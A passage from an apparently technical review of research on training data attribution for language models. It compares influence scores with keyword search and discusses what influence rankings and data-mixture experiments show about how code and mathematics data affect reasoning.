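Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores identify text that a model demonstrably learned from. They trained one model on a whole corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. If only the model trained on the whole corpus gets a query right, it presumably learned the answer from the removed sentences, so those sentences should rank highly in influence for that query.

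The models used the GPT-2 architecture, had 125 or 356 million parameters, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. Each query was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model passed if it assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. The researchers scored a sample of 5 million training sentences and ranked them by influence contrast, a training sentence's influence on the grammatical sentence minus its influence on the ungrammatical one. For comparison, they used BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The table shows the results for the largest token budget.

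| Construction | Example pair | Accuracy, full → filtered corpus | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few / all cars | 98.1 → 91.3 | 77% | 78% | 86% | Below K-FAC |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing / I'm playing anymore | 86.0 → 54.0 | 35% | 45% | 51% | Below K-FAC |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran / Which ran girls | 58.7 → 44.5 | 37% | 15% | 50% | About equal to K-FAC |
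| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0 → 49.9 | 12% | 20% | 30% | 100% |

The percentages under the methods show the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the target property. K-FAC was the best of the three influence methods on every construction, but it missed most of the target sentences for reflexives, while a search for the right pronoun found them every time. Most of the target sentences K-FAC did find repeated the query's key word (79 per cent for words that need a negation and at least 88 per cent for the other constructions).

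Sindlinger and colleagues also used a benchmark of facts, such as the capital of Poland, and a second corpus of 4.8 billion tokens from Wikipedia. The target sentences were those that mention both parts of a fact. Recovery reached at most 35 per cent on the openly licensed text and 26 per cent on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. BM25 did worse than the best influence method, partly because the ranking rule subtracts each sentence's score for a false version of the fact from its score for the correct one. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels "Paris" and leaves only the names of the countries. Ranking sentences by the correct version alone improved BM25 substantially.

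Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" also teaches a model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Of K-FAC's top ten sentences from Wikipedia, 66 per cent mentioned only one of a fact's two parts, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because scaling all gradients to equal length gives a single name in a short sentence a lot of weight. There is some evidence that indirectly relevant text matters. In a study that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, William Dai and colleagues removed influential sentences that lacked the construction, and accuracy fell more than when they removed random ones.

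The known answers are less certain than they appear. On Wikipedia, the model trained on filtered text missed 261 facts that the full model got right, but got 158 right that the full model missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that these gains arose because filtering removed competing wrong answers. The two models also saw their sentences in different orders, so chance may explain some of the gains and a similar number of the losses. With 68 million tokens, filtering out reflexives raised accuracy from 58.1 to 61.7 per cent, although recovery of reflexive sentences was higher at the small budgets than at the large ones. This suggests that the scores partly measure similarity to the query, whether or not the model depended on the text. Each model also comes from a single training run.

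Averages were more reliable than individual rankings. In most combinations of construction, method and token budget, target sentences had a higher average contrast than other sentences, even when few of them ranked in the top ten. This suggests that studies that average scores across whole regions of a corpus are more reliable than those that inspect a few top documents.

### Documents that state a fact

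Chang and colleagues had already found a gap between influence and relevance in a much larger model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the 160 billion tokens of C4 and scored every passage in the corpus for 5,415 factual prompts, such as one about which country Carleton College is in. They then checked whether the highest-ranked passages stated the fact. To test whether training on these passages changed the model, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

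| Ranking method | Prompts with a fact-stating passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko, which compares texts by meaning | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

TrackStar was clearly worse at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages it found had more effect on the model. In a similar test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's selections had more effect (a rise of 0.90 per cent) than sentences known to state the fact (0.52 per cent). Many of TrackStar's selections supported the answer indirectly. For example, a passage saying that a person was born in Amsterdam helps a model predict that his native language is Dutch. The model also seems to have drawn on a text about another man named Alemayehu to predict where Alemayehu Shumye, an Ethiopian, died, perhaps because it associates the name with the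 country.

The case for a different notion of relevance is strong because a model can answer correctly from general associations, and the filtering experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues suggests that it often does. Their full model knew 659 facts supported by Wikipedia. The filtered model still got 398 of these (60 per cent) right, although it had trained without the sentences they had identified as mentioning both parts of the fact. Some of those correct answers may have come from sentences that the filter missed because they used alternative names, and the benchmark makes guessing easier by listing possible answers.

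*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 ways of ranking training examples on seven fine-tuned models. Rankings based on gradients, on shared words and on text embeddings agreed little with one another. The pattern of agreement was much the same for all seven models, which suggests that it is not just noise.

Some of TrackStar's results are failures, however. For a query about the city where Cadillac was founded, its top passage advertised a podcast about games and comics. Passages that repeated one phrase many times also ranked highly. Chang and colleagues suggest that because a model learns common facts early, the passages that taught them produce only small gradients by the end of training. The one-step test also favours gradient methods, because a training step on a passage changes the query's loss by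 roughly the learning rate times the product of the passage's and the query's gradients, which is close to what these methods calculate. And because the test adds text at the end of training, it cannot show what the model would have lost if that text had been missing from the start.

TrackStar's advantage did not carry over to a smaller model. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a GPT-2-style model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia, then took one training step on the top ten passages for each generated sentence. BM25's passages changed the sentence's probability by 57 per cent on average, TrackStar's by 8.9 per cent and random ones by 8.8 per cent. They were promoting a rival method, counted falls in probability as well as rises, and left out TrackStar's adjustment for the queries, so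 the results do not directly contradict those of Chang and colleagues. But they show that TrackStar can do no better than chance at the task it is supposed to suit.

Keyword search is therefore better for finding where a corpus states a fact. Influence scores can identify passages that helped the model but that keyword search misses, although a high score alone does not establish that a passage helped.

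### Toxic documents and toxic tokens

The study of toxic language by Coalson and colleagues shows that influence scores can be a poor guide to which documents to delete and still lead to a successful change in training. They used EK-FAC to rank web documents against a single query, the average gradient of many toxic sentences. Deleting the top-ranked documents barely reduced toxicity, partly because toxic and harmless text share many common words.

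Their revised method subtracts the average gradient of harmless sentences from the toxic one, so the contributions of shared words largely cancel out. It also scores individual tokens. A document's loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its influence score is also a sum over tokens, and the method can pick out a toxic sentence in an otherwise useful document. The researchers selected the tokens with the top 1 per cent of scores, starting with documents that had many of them, and included neighbouring tokens, up to a limit of 2 per cent of the corpus. During training they reversed the sign of the loss on these tokens, so the model learned to make them less probable.

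They tested each model by generating 25 continuations for each of up to 10,000 prompts. In a model with 160 million parameters, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 56 to 5 per cent. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 4 per cent, compared with 21 per cent when they deleted the top half of documents. The side effects were worse in larger models. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the share fell from 59 to 9 per cent, but perplexity rose by 29 per cent.

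For comparison, they also used clean text to replace every document that a toxicity classifier flagged. This left the share at 30 per cent in the 160-million-parameter model, even though the same classifier judged the results. Influence scores on tokens therefore worked much better than a classifier's scores on documents, but the scores were not the only difference, because the classifier method removes text while the influence method trains the model to avoid it. The comparison with the failed deletion experiment has the same weakness, since the successful method changed the query, the unit of text and the treatment of the selected text at once. Deleting the selected tokens instead of penalising them, or penalising whole documents, would show how much of the improvement came from scoring tokens.

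## Which documents influence answers to reasoning questions

A language model that correctly works out (7 − 4) × 7 may be recalling 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21 from its corpus, or it may have learned a method that also works for other numbers. The difference matters for choosing data because recall requires a corpus that covers every case, while a model might learn a method from a modest number of good demonstrations. Researchers first studied this by counting words and numbers in the corpus, and later by computing influence scores.

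### Counting numbers and phrases

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often numbers occur in the Pile and tested three models trained on it. In the arithmetic questions, the first number was a common one below 100 and the second ranged from 1 to 50. The performance gap is accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms minus accuracy on the least frequent tenth. A term is the first number in an arithmetic question, or a number paired with a unit of time in a conversion question. The table gives results for the largest model, GPT-J (6 billion parameters).

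| Task | Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
| Years to months | 16 | 56.7% | 58.7 points |
| Decades to years | 16 | 100% | 0 |

GPT-J's accuracy at multiplication differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, although a model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with either. Even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, its training corpus. Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the differences in accuracy, which could also arise because small and round numbers are both more common and easier to multiply. Training a model on a corpus with altered number frequencies would show whether frequency itself has an effect.

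Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, counted pairs of related phrases in the Pile, one from a question and one from its answer, to estimate how often the answer's phrase accompanies the question's. They correlated this estimate with the probability that Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, assign to the answer's phrase. They call a high correlation memorization and a low one generalization. On trivia questions, the correlation exceeded 0.35 and grew with model size. On MMLU it shrank with model size, and on GSM8K and translation it was not significant.

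The GSM8K result does not fully support their conclusion that reasoning depends on generalization. The Pythia models solve less than 5 per cent of GSM8K, and a model that is guessing also produces probabilities unrelated to the corpus, which their definition counts as generalization. Low accuracy also weakens the evidence from another experiment. When GPT-4o rewrote the instructions in wording that is rarer in the corpus, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model solved 3.1 per cent of GSM8K, compared with 2.5 per cent with more common wording. The difference was larger on trivia, where the model scored 36.4 per cent with the common wording and 29.8 per cent with the rarer wording.

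### Ranking 5 million documents

Counts can show that accuracy follows frequency, but they don't identify the documents a model learned from. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to find those documents for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same private corpus. Scoring the whole corpus for one question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so they drew six documents from every training batch. The resulting sample had 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens, in roughly the same proportions as the whole corpus.

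| Type of question | 7B model | 35B model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 40 | 40 | How tall is the world's tallest mountain? |
| Two-step arithmetic | 20 | – | (7 − 4) × 7 |
| Slope of a line | 20 | 20 | The line through (93, 28) and (74, 47) |
| Linear equation | – | 20 | 5x + 21 = 91 |
| Control resembling a fact | 10 | 10 | A question about a mountain on an invented planet, with its height given |
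| Control resembling reasoning | 10 | 10 | The slope is −22. What is the slope? |

Each model answered half of its factual questions correctly, and in a larger test it scored at least 80 per cent on the types of reasoning task used. The researchers used EK-FAC to estimate how much each document raised or lowered the log-probability of the model's whole answer, including the reasoning steps. They divided this estimate by the answer's total loss in nats to make long and short answers comparable.

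They also tested whether EK-FAC finds examples that affect accuracy. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading questions, many of which require counting or subtraction. When they removed the 2,000 examples with the highest scores and trained again, accuracy was 38 per cent, compared with 57 per cent after removing 2,000 at random. This is good evidence that the scores are useful for fine-tuning data, but weaker evidence for pretraining data, because they removed none of it.

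### What ranks highly for facts and for reasoning

For every pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues correlated the scores of all 5 million documents on one question with their scores on the other. A high correlation means that the same documents help, and the same documents hurt, on both questions.

| Measure | Facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation within a type, 7B | 0.06 | 0.32 (slopes) |
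| Average correlation within a type, 35B | 0.03 | 0.16 (linear equations) |
| Correctly answered questions with the answer in the top 500 documents, 7B | 55% | 7% |
| The same, 35B | 30% | 0% |
| Share of Stack Exchange pages in the top 50, relative to the corpus | Below 1 | 50 times (7B), 62 times (35B) |
| Share of other code among the top 5,000 to 50,000, relative to the corpus | About half | About twice |

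The correlations were strongest for slope questions in the larger model. Questions of different types showed almost no correlation, even when both types involved subtraction.

Many of the most influential documents for questions about slopes explain how to calculate one. The top 100 documents included such an explanation for 16 of the 20 questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. Seven different documents gave the method as program code, including a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line through two points, and 13 gave it as a formula. For factual questions, Wikipedia appeared among the top documents at five to six times its share of the corpus, and a collection of mathematics and trivia questions appeared at 16 to 27 times its share. That collection was also heavily over-represented for reasoning questions.

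The influence per nat was usually lower for reasoning than for facts, and it varied less from question to question. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models depend less on any single document when they reason. But relative to its smaller total, influence was slightly more concentrated for reasoning. The scores of the top 500 documents roughly followed a power law:

score ∝ rank^α

For questions that the 35B model answered correctly, the exponent α averaged −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts, so the 500th document has 11 per cent of the first document's score for reasoning and 14 per cent for facts. Ruis and colleagues had expected scores to fall faster for facts, and suggest that models may need to see a fact many times to memorize it. Noise could also explain the result, since the question with the steepest curve asks for a slope, but its top document is a page about a lunar eclipse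 in 1946.

### From rankings to procedures

The argument that the models learned procedures has five premises:

1. Influence scores identify the documents that an answer depends on.
2. If a model recalled the results of its calculations, documents containing those results would rank highly, and different questions would have different top documents.
3. Such documents seldom rank highly, although the sample contains some.
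4. The same documents rank highly for questions that apply one procedure to different numbers.
5. Many of these documents describe the procedure or carry it out.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues conclude that the models learned the procedure from these documents and apply it to new numbers. In a blog post about the study, they write that the lead author had expected to find the models recalling answers.

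#### Missing answers

Answers are rare among the top documents, but this is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. For the 35B model, the researchers found no complete answer to a reasoning question anywhere in the part of the sample they searched, so the 0 per cent doesn't show that answers don't influence the model. For the 7B model, they found three complete answers, two of which were in the top 500 documents.

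There is more data on the results of single steps, such as 5 + 4 = 9. Of the 43 documents found to contain a result that the 7B model needed, 9 were in the top 0.02 per cent, compared with 35 of the 73 documents found to contain answers to factual questions. Documents containing answers therefore rank highly less often for reasoning than for facts, but still much more often than by chance. The model may not be recalling the results, because a page that contains 5 − 3 = 2 is likely to contain other arithmetic that could explain its high rank. For example, one such page, a worksheet on the order of operations, ranks in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, most of which do not involve 5 − 3.

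Another possible explanation is that the documents that matter most for reasoning are so rare that the small sample of 2.5 billion tokens includes none of them. Ruis and colleagues reply that the top documents are clearly relevant and that sums with small numbers are not rare. This reply is convincing for 7 − 4, but less convincing for the larger numbers in the slope questions.

#### Shared format

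Similar layout might also produce the correlations. The correlation was 0.89 for two slope answers from the 35B model that differed only in their numbers, and 0.55 for two from the 7B model that used the same method and had the same result but different line breaks.

The control questions were meant to measure this effect. One of them, which states the slope and then asks for it, had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the 7B model's slope questions. For a stricter test, the researchers found the highest correlation between a reasoning question and any question of another kind, then counted the pairs within the reasoning type that exceeded it.

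| Type of question | Pairs above the threshold, out of 190 |
|---|---|
| Slopes, 35B | 138 |
| Slopes, 7B | 120 |
| Arithmetic, 7B | 84 |
| Linear equations, 35B | 34 |

Ruis and colleagues accept that superficial similarity explains most of the correlation for linear equations. This is consistent with the labels they had a larger model assign to the top documents, describing how each related to the question. For linear equations, the model assigned "contains equations but does not solve them" 13,434 times and "solves an equation" 2,415 times.

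The evidence for slopes is much better, but the controls don't fully separate method from layout. The control answers are shorter than the real answers and contain no calculations, so they differ in both method and layout. A better control would keep the layout of a slope answer but change the method, for example by asking for the product of the two differences instead of their ratio.

#### Base model, fine-tuned model and missing layers

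Ruis and colleagues generated the answers with fine-tuned versions of the models, because the base models follow instructions poorly, but computed the document gradients with the base models. They did not score the fine-tuning data, from which the models may have learned how to set out a solution, and perhaps some of the mathematics. They cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing abilities. Even so, a document may score highly because it resembles the style the models learned in fine-tuning.

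The scores also leave out the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. If these layers contribute more to reasoning than to recall, leaving them out would lower the scores for reasoning. The controls, which require neither recall from the corpus nor calculation, had higher and more variable influence per nat than the reasoning questions, so a high score is not a sign of recall.

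#### How far the conclusion reaches

Code and Stack Exchange pages are over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents. They are also over-represented for the control questions that resemble reasoning questions, so much of their influence may come from the format of questions and solutions. Papers from arXiv are less over-represented for the controls, which makes them more likely to affect the mathematics itself. Testing whether code improves reasoning requires experiments that change the amount of code in the corpus.

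The most influential documents also differ between the 7B and 35B models. On the 36 questions they share, the average correlation between the two models' document scores was 0.02. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models learn different things from the same text. Six documents explaining slopes did rank in the top 100 for both models. Still, anyone using a small model's rankings to choose documents for a larger one should expect most of the ranking to change.

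The study covers three simple kinds of school mathematics, and Ruis and colleagues report no evidence that learning one kind helped with another. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that models learn methods for slopes and simple arithmetic from documents that demonstrate them, but it does not identify data that supports reasoning in general.

### Recalled numbers and learned methods

These findings are compatible with those of Razeghi and colleagues. A model may follow the correct steps for calculating a slope and still get an unfamiliar product wrong. Razeghi and colleagues measured whether the final number was right, whereas the influence scores cover the whole written solution, most of which is words and layout. The particular numbers in a solution hardly affected the correlations between rankings. The tasks also differed in difficulty, as GPT-J got most multiplications wrong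 while the Cohere models could do most of their tasks. Ruis and colleagues themselves expect models to memorize answers that occur often enough.

One experiment gives some support to this division. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to sort the components of weight matrices in OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, by how much they affect the loss across many documents. Components with little average effect were more active when the model recited memorized passages. Deleting them reduced recitation but also impaired arithmetic and factual recall. The model could still reason logically and answer questions from a supplied text.

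Arithmetic thus behaved more like factual recall than like logical reasoning. Merullo and colleagues suggest that it relies on specialized parts of the network, but they do not conclude that the model had memorized individual sums. Those parts could hold either a narrow method or a table of results. Both this experiment and the rankings are consistent with a model that sets out the steps separately from calculating each result, but neither study tested this directly.

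Later work measures frequency for single tokens rather than whole questions. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) compares the probabilities of a model's 20 most likely next tokens with how often each follows the preceding words in the corpus. Applying such a measure separately to the numbers and the connecting words could test the division.

### Influence in fine-tuning data

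*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (Kou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) also used EK-FAC, but on fine-tuning data, so its results concern examples that improve reasoning in a model that has already learned from a large corpus. The model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, fine-tuned on mathematics and code. Examples from each subject had the most influence on that subject, but some code examples also scored highly for mathematics, and some mathematics examples for code. Hard mathematics problems scored higher than easy ones for both subjects. Length may explain part of this, because harder problems tend to have longer solutions and an example's score is a sum over its tokens.

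They then studied two Qwen2.5 models and 17,000 problems with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Hard mathematics and code problems had the most influence on mathematics, and easy code problems had the most influence on code. To test this, they replaced easy mathematics with hard mathematics and hard code with easy code, keeping the number of examples the same. They also tried the reverse.

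| Model and training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| 7B, harder mathematics and easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| 7B, easier mathematics and harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| 14B, original | 20.0 | 13.3 | 84.4 | 45.3 |
| 14B, harder mathematics and easier code | 23.0 | 23.3 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
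| 14B, easier mathematics and harder code | 20.0 | 23.3 | 83.0 | 43.8 |

The doubled score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, is weak evidence for the rankings because it amounts to only three more problems out of 30. The opposite replacement also raised the 7B model's scores on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and it raised the 14B model's AIME 2025 score as much as the recommended replacement did. The code results support the rankings better, since the recommended data beat the opposite data by 5.3 points in the 7B model. Both replacements changed the mathematics and code data at once, so it is impossible to tell which change mattered.

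Kou and colleagues also scored individual sentences. Passages in which the solution tries another approach after reaching the right answer had a positive influence, although other researchers had considered them wasteful. Training without these passages lowered the 7B model's score on MATH-500 from 77.2 to 73.8 and on LiveCodeBench from 33.8 to 32.0. These drops fit the influence scores, but removing the passages also left the model with less text to learn from.

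### Training on procedures

Cohere's corpus is private, so outsiders cannot repeat the document ranking on the same data. A close replication would need an open model such as Olmo 3 and new controls for format. Other experiments have tested related ideas by changing a model's training data.

*Backtracking Mathematical Reasoning of Language Models to the Pretraining Data* describes continued training on selected parts of a model's corpus. Training on mathematics improved simple arithmetic but could not account for performance on problems that require written steps. Training on code improved performance with written steps but made arithmetic worse. This is consistent with the idea that choosing the steps and calculating the results depend partly on different data. However, the experiment added text only at the end of training.

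Some researchers train models on abstract sequences produced by simple rules, which contain procedures but no facts about the world. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), different kinds of sequence helped small models with different algorithmic tasks, and some combinations brought no benefit. Such sequences prepared models for multiplication better than ordinary web text did. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that starting with a short stage of abstract data also improves later training on language, code and mathematics, including in larger models. These experiments show that models can learn something reusable from procedures alone. They don't show that ordinary models learn to reason from documents such as a web page about slopes, which is very different from an abstract sequence.

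*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) is more relevant to the correlation between questions. In a synthetic setting, models trained to predict the next token developed reusable internal components when different sources of text shared an underlying mechanism. Fine-tuning on invented algorithms written only in Python also carried over to other programming languages. A model can therefore learn a procedure that does not depend on the form in which it appeared. The layout objection is that the Cohere models may not have done so.

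Procedures can also help without any training. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) compares two kinds of notes given to a reasoning model with the question. Solution plans and ways of checking an answer generally helped more than definitions, formulas and theorems. This shows that procedures are useful to a model that can already reason, but not that the model learned to reason from similar text. To test that, researchers would have to remove worked solutions from a corpus, replace them with text on the same subjects in a similar layout, and retrain the model.

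## Whether code and mathematics improve general reasoning

Influence rankings like those of Ruis and colleagues cannot show whether training a model on more code would make it reason better. Many developers have assumed it would since 2022, when researchers compared existing models and noticed that those trained on code tended to reason well. Those models also differed in size and in the rest of their data, so later researchers trained models to isolate the effect of code.

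### Early experiments with code

In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with PanGu, an existing model of the same size trained on a similar 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text. They also tested a larger PanGu model trained only on text.

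| Test | Text, 2.6B | Text and code, 2.6B | Text, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic exam | 36.4 | 40.9 | 45.5 |
| Legal exam (JEC-QA) | 27.0 | 28.7 | 27.0 |
| School science (ScienceQA) | 45.9 | 46.1 | 45.2 |
| Analogies (E-KAR) | 32.2 | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| Questions about code (CosQA) | 47.0 | 50.5 | 46.9 |

The model with code beat the text model of the same size on every reasoning test, but mostly by small margins. All the logic scores are multiples of 1/22, so the gain of 4.5 points is probably a single question. On a reading test that requires extracting an answer from a passage, the model with code scored 8.7, compared with 15.3 for the text model. The design also has a basic flaw, because the code was added to the text and so gave the second model 50% more data. Another 50 gigabytes of news articles might have helped as much. The two models also used different tokenizers.

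*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem by replacing part of the web text with Python. In models with 4.2 billion parameters, replacing up to 50 per cent of the text left scores on language tasks unchanged and greatly improved scores on bAbI, a set of short artificial stories that test whether a model can keep track of people and objects. The gain was less clear with a different web corpus, probably because that corpus already contained some code.

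In the most extensive of these studies, *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues at Cohere (2025) trained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. They averaged 11 language benchmarks, including SocialIQA and HellaSwag, into a reasoning score. The best model had 25 per cent code and scored 3.4 per cent higher than the model without code, a gain of less than two points on an average near 50. Reasoning scores stayed near that level up to 75 per cent code, but the all-code model scored 18.3 per cent lower than the model without code. Scores for factual knowledge fell by 3.4 per cent at 25 per cent code and by 31 per cent at 75 per cent.

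A code share of 25 per cent became a common reference point, but the experiment included no shares between 0 and 25 per cent, and scores changed little between 25 and 75 per cent. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pools results from existing models, estimates that the best share for language tasks is 15 to 25 per cent.

Aryabumi and colleagues found larger gains from training on code first and then mostly on text. Some of these gains disappeared in the cooldown, a short final stage with better data and a falling learning rate. Every recipe ended with a cooldown of 40 billion tokens, of which 8 billion were code.

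| Training before the cooldown | Reasoning before cooldown | Reasoning after cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.0 | 54.1 |
| Half code throughout | 51.8 | 53.2 |
| Half code, then 90% text | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| All code, then 90% text | 53.3 | 52.1 |

The often-quoted gain of 8.2 per cent is the relative increase from a score of 49.0 to 53.0 between two recipes before the cooldown. After the cooldown, the same two recipes are 0.8 points apart, and the text-only recipe beats the other two. A small amount of code during the cooldown, together with better text, made up for nearly all of the code that the text-only model had missed. The scores after the cooldown are therefore more relevant to choosing a full training recipe.

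None of the 11 benchmarks tests mathematics. In an appendix, Aryabumi and colleagues report that including code in the cooldown raised accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, from 2.9 to 4.1 per cent, but the models still solved hardly any of the problems.

"Reasoning" may also be too broad a category. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) found that more code improved arithmetic and tasks with formally structured output, such as translating a sentence into a logical form. More code could also harm performance on purely linguistic tasks and factual questions.

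### Code before mathematics

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether code prepares a model to learn mathematics. They started from a general model with 1.3 billion parameters and continued its training in several ways. In the tests with Python, the model writes a program, and the program's output counts as its answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult tasks, most of which need several steps of reasoning.

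| Further training | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K with Python | MATH with Python | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 24.5 | 28.1 |
| 400B general text | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 25.9 | 27.7 |
| 400B general text, then 150B mathematics | 19.1 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 6.7 | 33.1 | 32.7 |
| 400B code | 5.9 | 3.6 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 31.5 |
| 400B code, then 150B mathematics | 21.9 | 15.3 | 17.4 | 9.4 | 36.2 | 35.3 |
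| 150B mathematics only | 20.5 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 6.5 | 32.3 | 32.5 |
| 400B code and 150B mathematics, mixed | 17.6 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 13.5 | 33.5 | 35.6 |

Code followed by mathematics beat general text followed by mathematics on all six tests. The comparison is fair because both models trained on the same number of tokens and the same amount of mathematics. Without Python, however, the lead was small, at 2.8 points on GSM8K (about 37 of the 1,319 problems) and 0.9 points on MATH. Half of the GSM8K lead arose because the model trained first on general text scored lower than the one with no first stage (19.1 against 20.5). With only one run of each kind, either difference could be due to chance.

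The last two rows, however, show that mixing code with the mathematics lowered GSM8K and MATH scores compared with mathematics alone, although the model saw just as much mathematics and 400 billion more tokens in total. Shao and colleagues suggest that a model this small lacks the capacity to absorb both at once. The mixture was by far the best for solving problems with Python, which is unsurprising because that test requires programming.

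The experiment gives good evidence that code helps a model solve mathematics problems by writing programs, and weaker evidence that it helps with written solutions, only if the code comes first. Training on code instead of general text also raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard by 3.8 points, which is the experiment's best evidence of a wider benefit. This gain fits Petty and colleagues' findings, because several of the benchmark's tasks involve formal expressions or tracking objects through a series of changes.

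### Removing standalone code

All these experiments treat code as a single kind of data. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) separate code from data that mixes code and language. They built a corpus of 10 trillion tokens with these two domains and five others: web pages, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text.

Their code domain contains programs and functions, mainly from GitHub, in files that are more than 60 per cent code after comments and boilerplate are removed. The mixed domain, called Code-NL, contains notebooks, question-and-answer pages and other documents that mix code with explanations, often to solve a problem in mathematics, finance or science. For example, a script that computes compound interest would count as code, but a web page that explains compound interest and then gives the script would count as Code-NL.

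Zhao and colleagues trained one model on all domains, one without code and one without mathematics. They kept the total number of tokens the same by increasing the remaining domains in proportion to their shares. All three training sets included Code-NL. They repeated this with models of several sizes. Some were dense models, and others were mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts.

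The training runs appear to have used only a fraction of the 10-trillion-token corpus. The settings listed for the 16-expert model are 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences each, so every sequence would need to be about 200,000 tokens long to cover the whole corpus.

The table gives scores on three mathematics tests and the average across all the mathematics tests reported for these models (eight for the mixture-of-experts models and seven for the dense ones). MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

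| Model | Training data | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | Everything | 54.6 | 26.4 | 10.2 | 33.8 |
| | Without code | 56.5 | 33.6 | 9.3 | 35.9 |
| | Without mathematics | 25.3 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 17.9 |
| 16 experts | Everything | 46.4 | 24.0 | 14.2 | 30.4 |
| | Without code | 49.7 | 27.0 | 10.8 | 31.3 |
| | Without mathematics | 22.3 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 16.6 |
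| Dense, 5B | Everything | 64.6 | 38.0 | 15.6 | 42.5 |
| | Without code | 63.1 | 45.4 | 12.9 | 43.9 |
| | Without mathematics | 44.3 | 11.6 | 2.7 | 26.9 |
| Dense, 1B | Everything | 27.0 | 22.8 | 4.2 | 24.1 |
| | Without code | 29.6 | 25.6 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| | Without mathematics | 11.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 11.3 |

Removing mathematics had by far the larger effect, cutting MATH-500 scores by more than 60 per cent at every model size. The 5B model still solved 44 per cent of GSM8K, presumably because web pages and Code-NL also contain plenty of school arithmetic.

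At every size, removing code raised MATH-500 scores by 2.8 to 7.4 points and lowered OlympiadBench scores by 0.9 to 3.6 points. Averaged over all the mathematics tests, models trained without code scored one to two points higher.

#### The 14.38 per cent drop

These results are much milder than the paper's main claim. Zhao and colleagues state that code lowers mathematics scores by 14.38 per cent on average, with the largest drops on hard problems. They report drops of 22.64 per cent on MATH, 47.16 per cent on OlympiadBench and 71.53 per cent on Minerva-Math, and almost no change on GSM8K.

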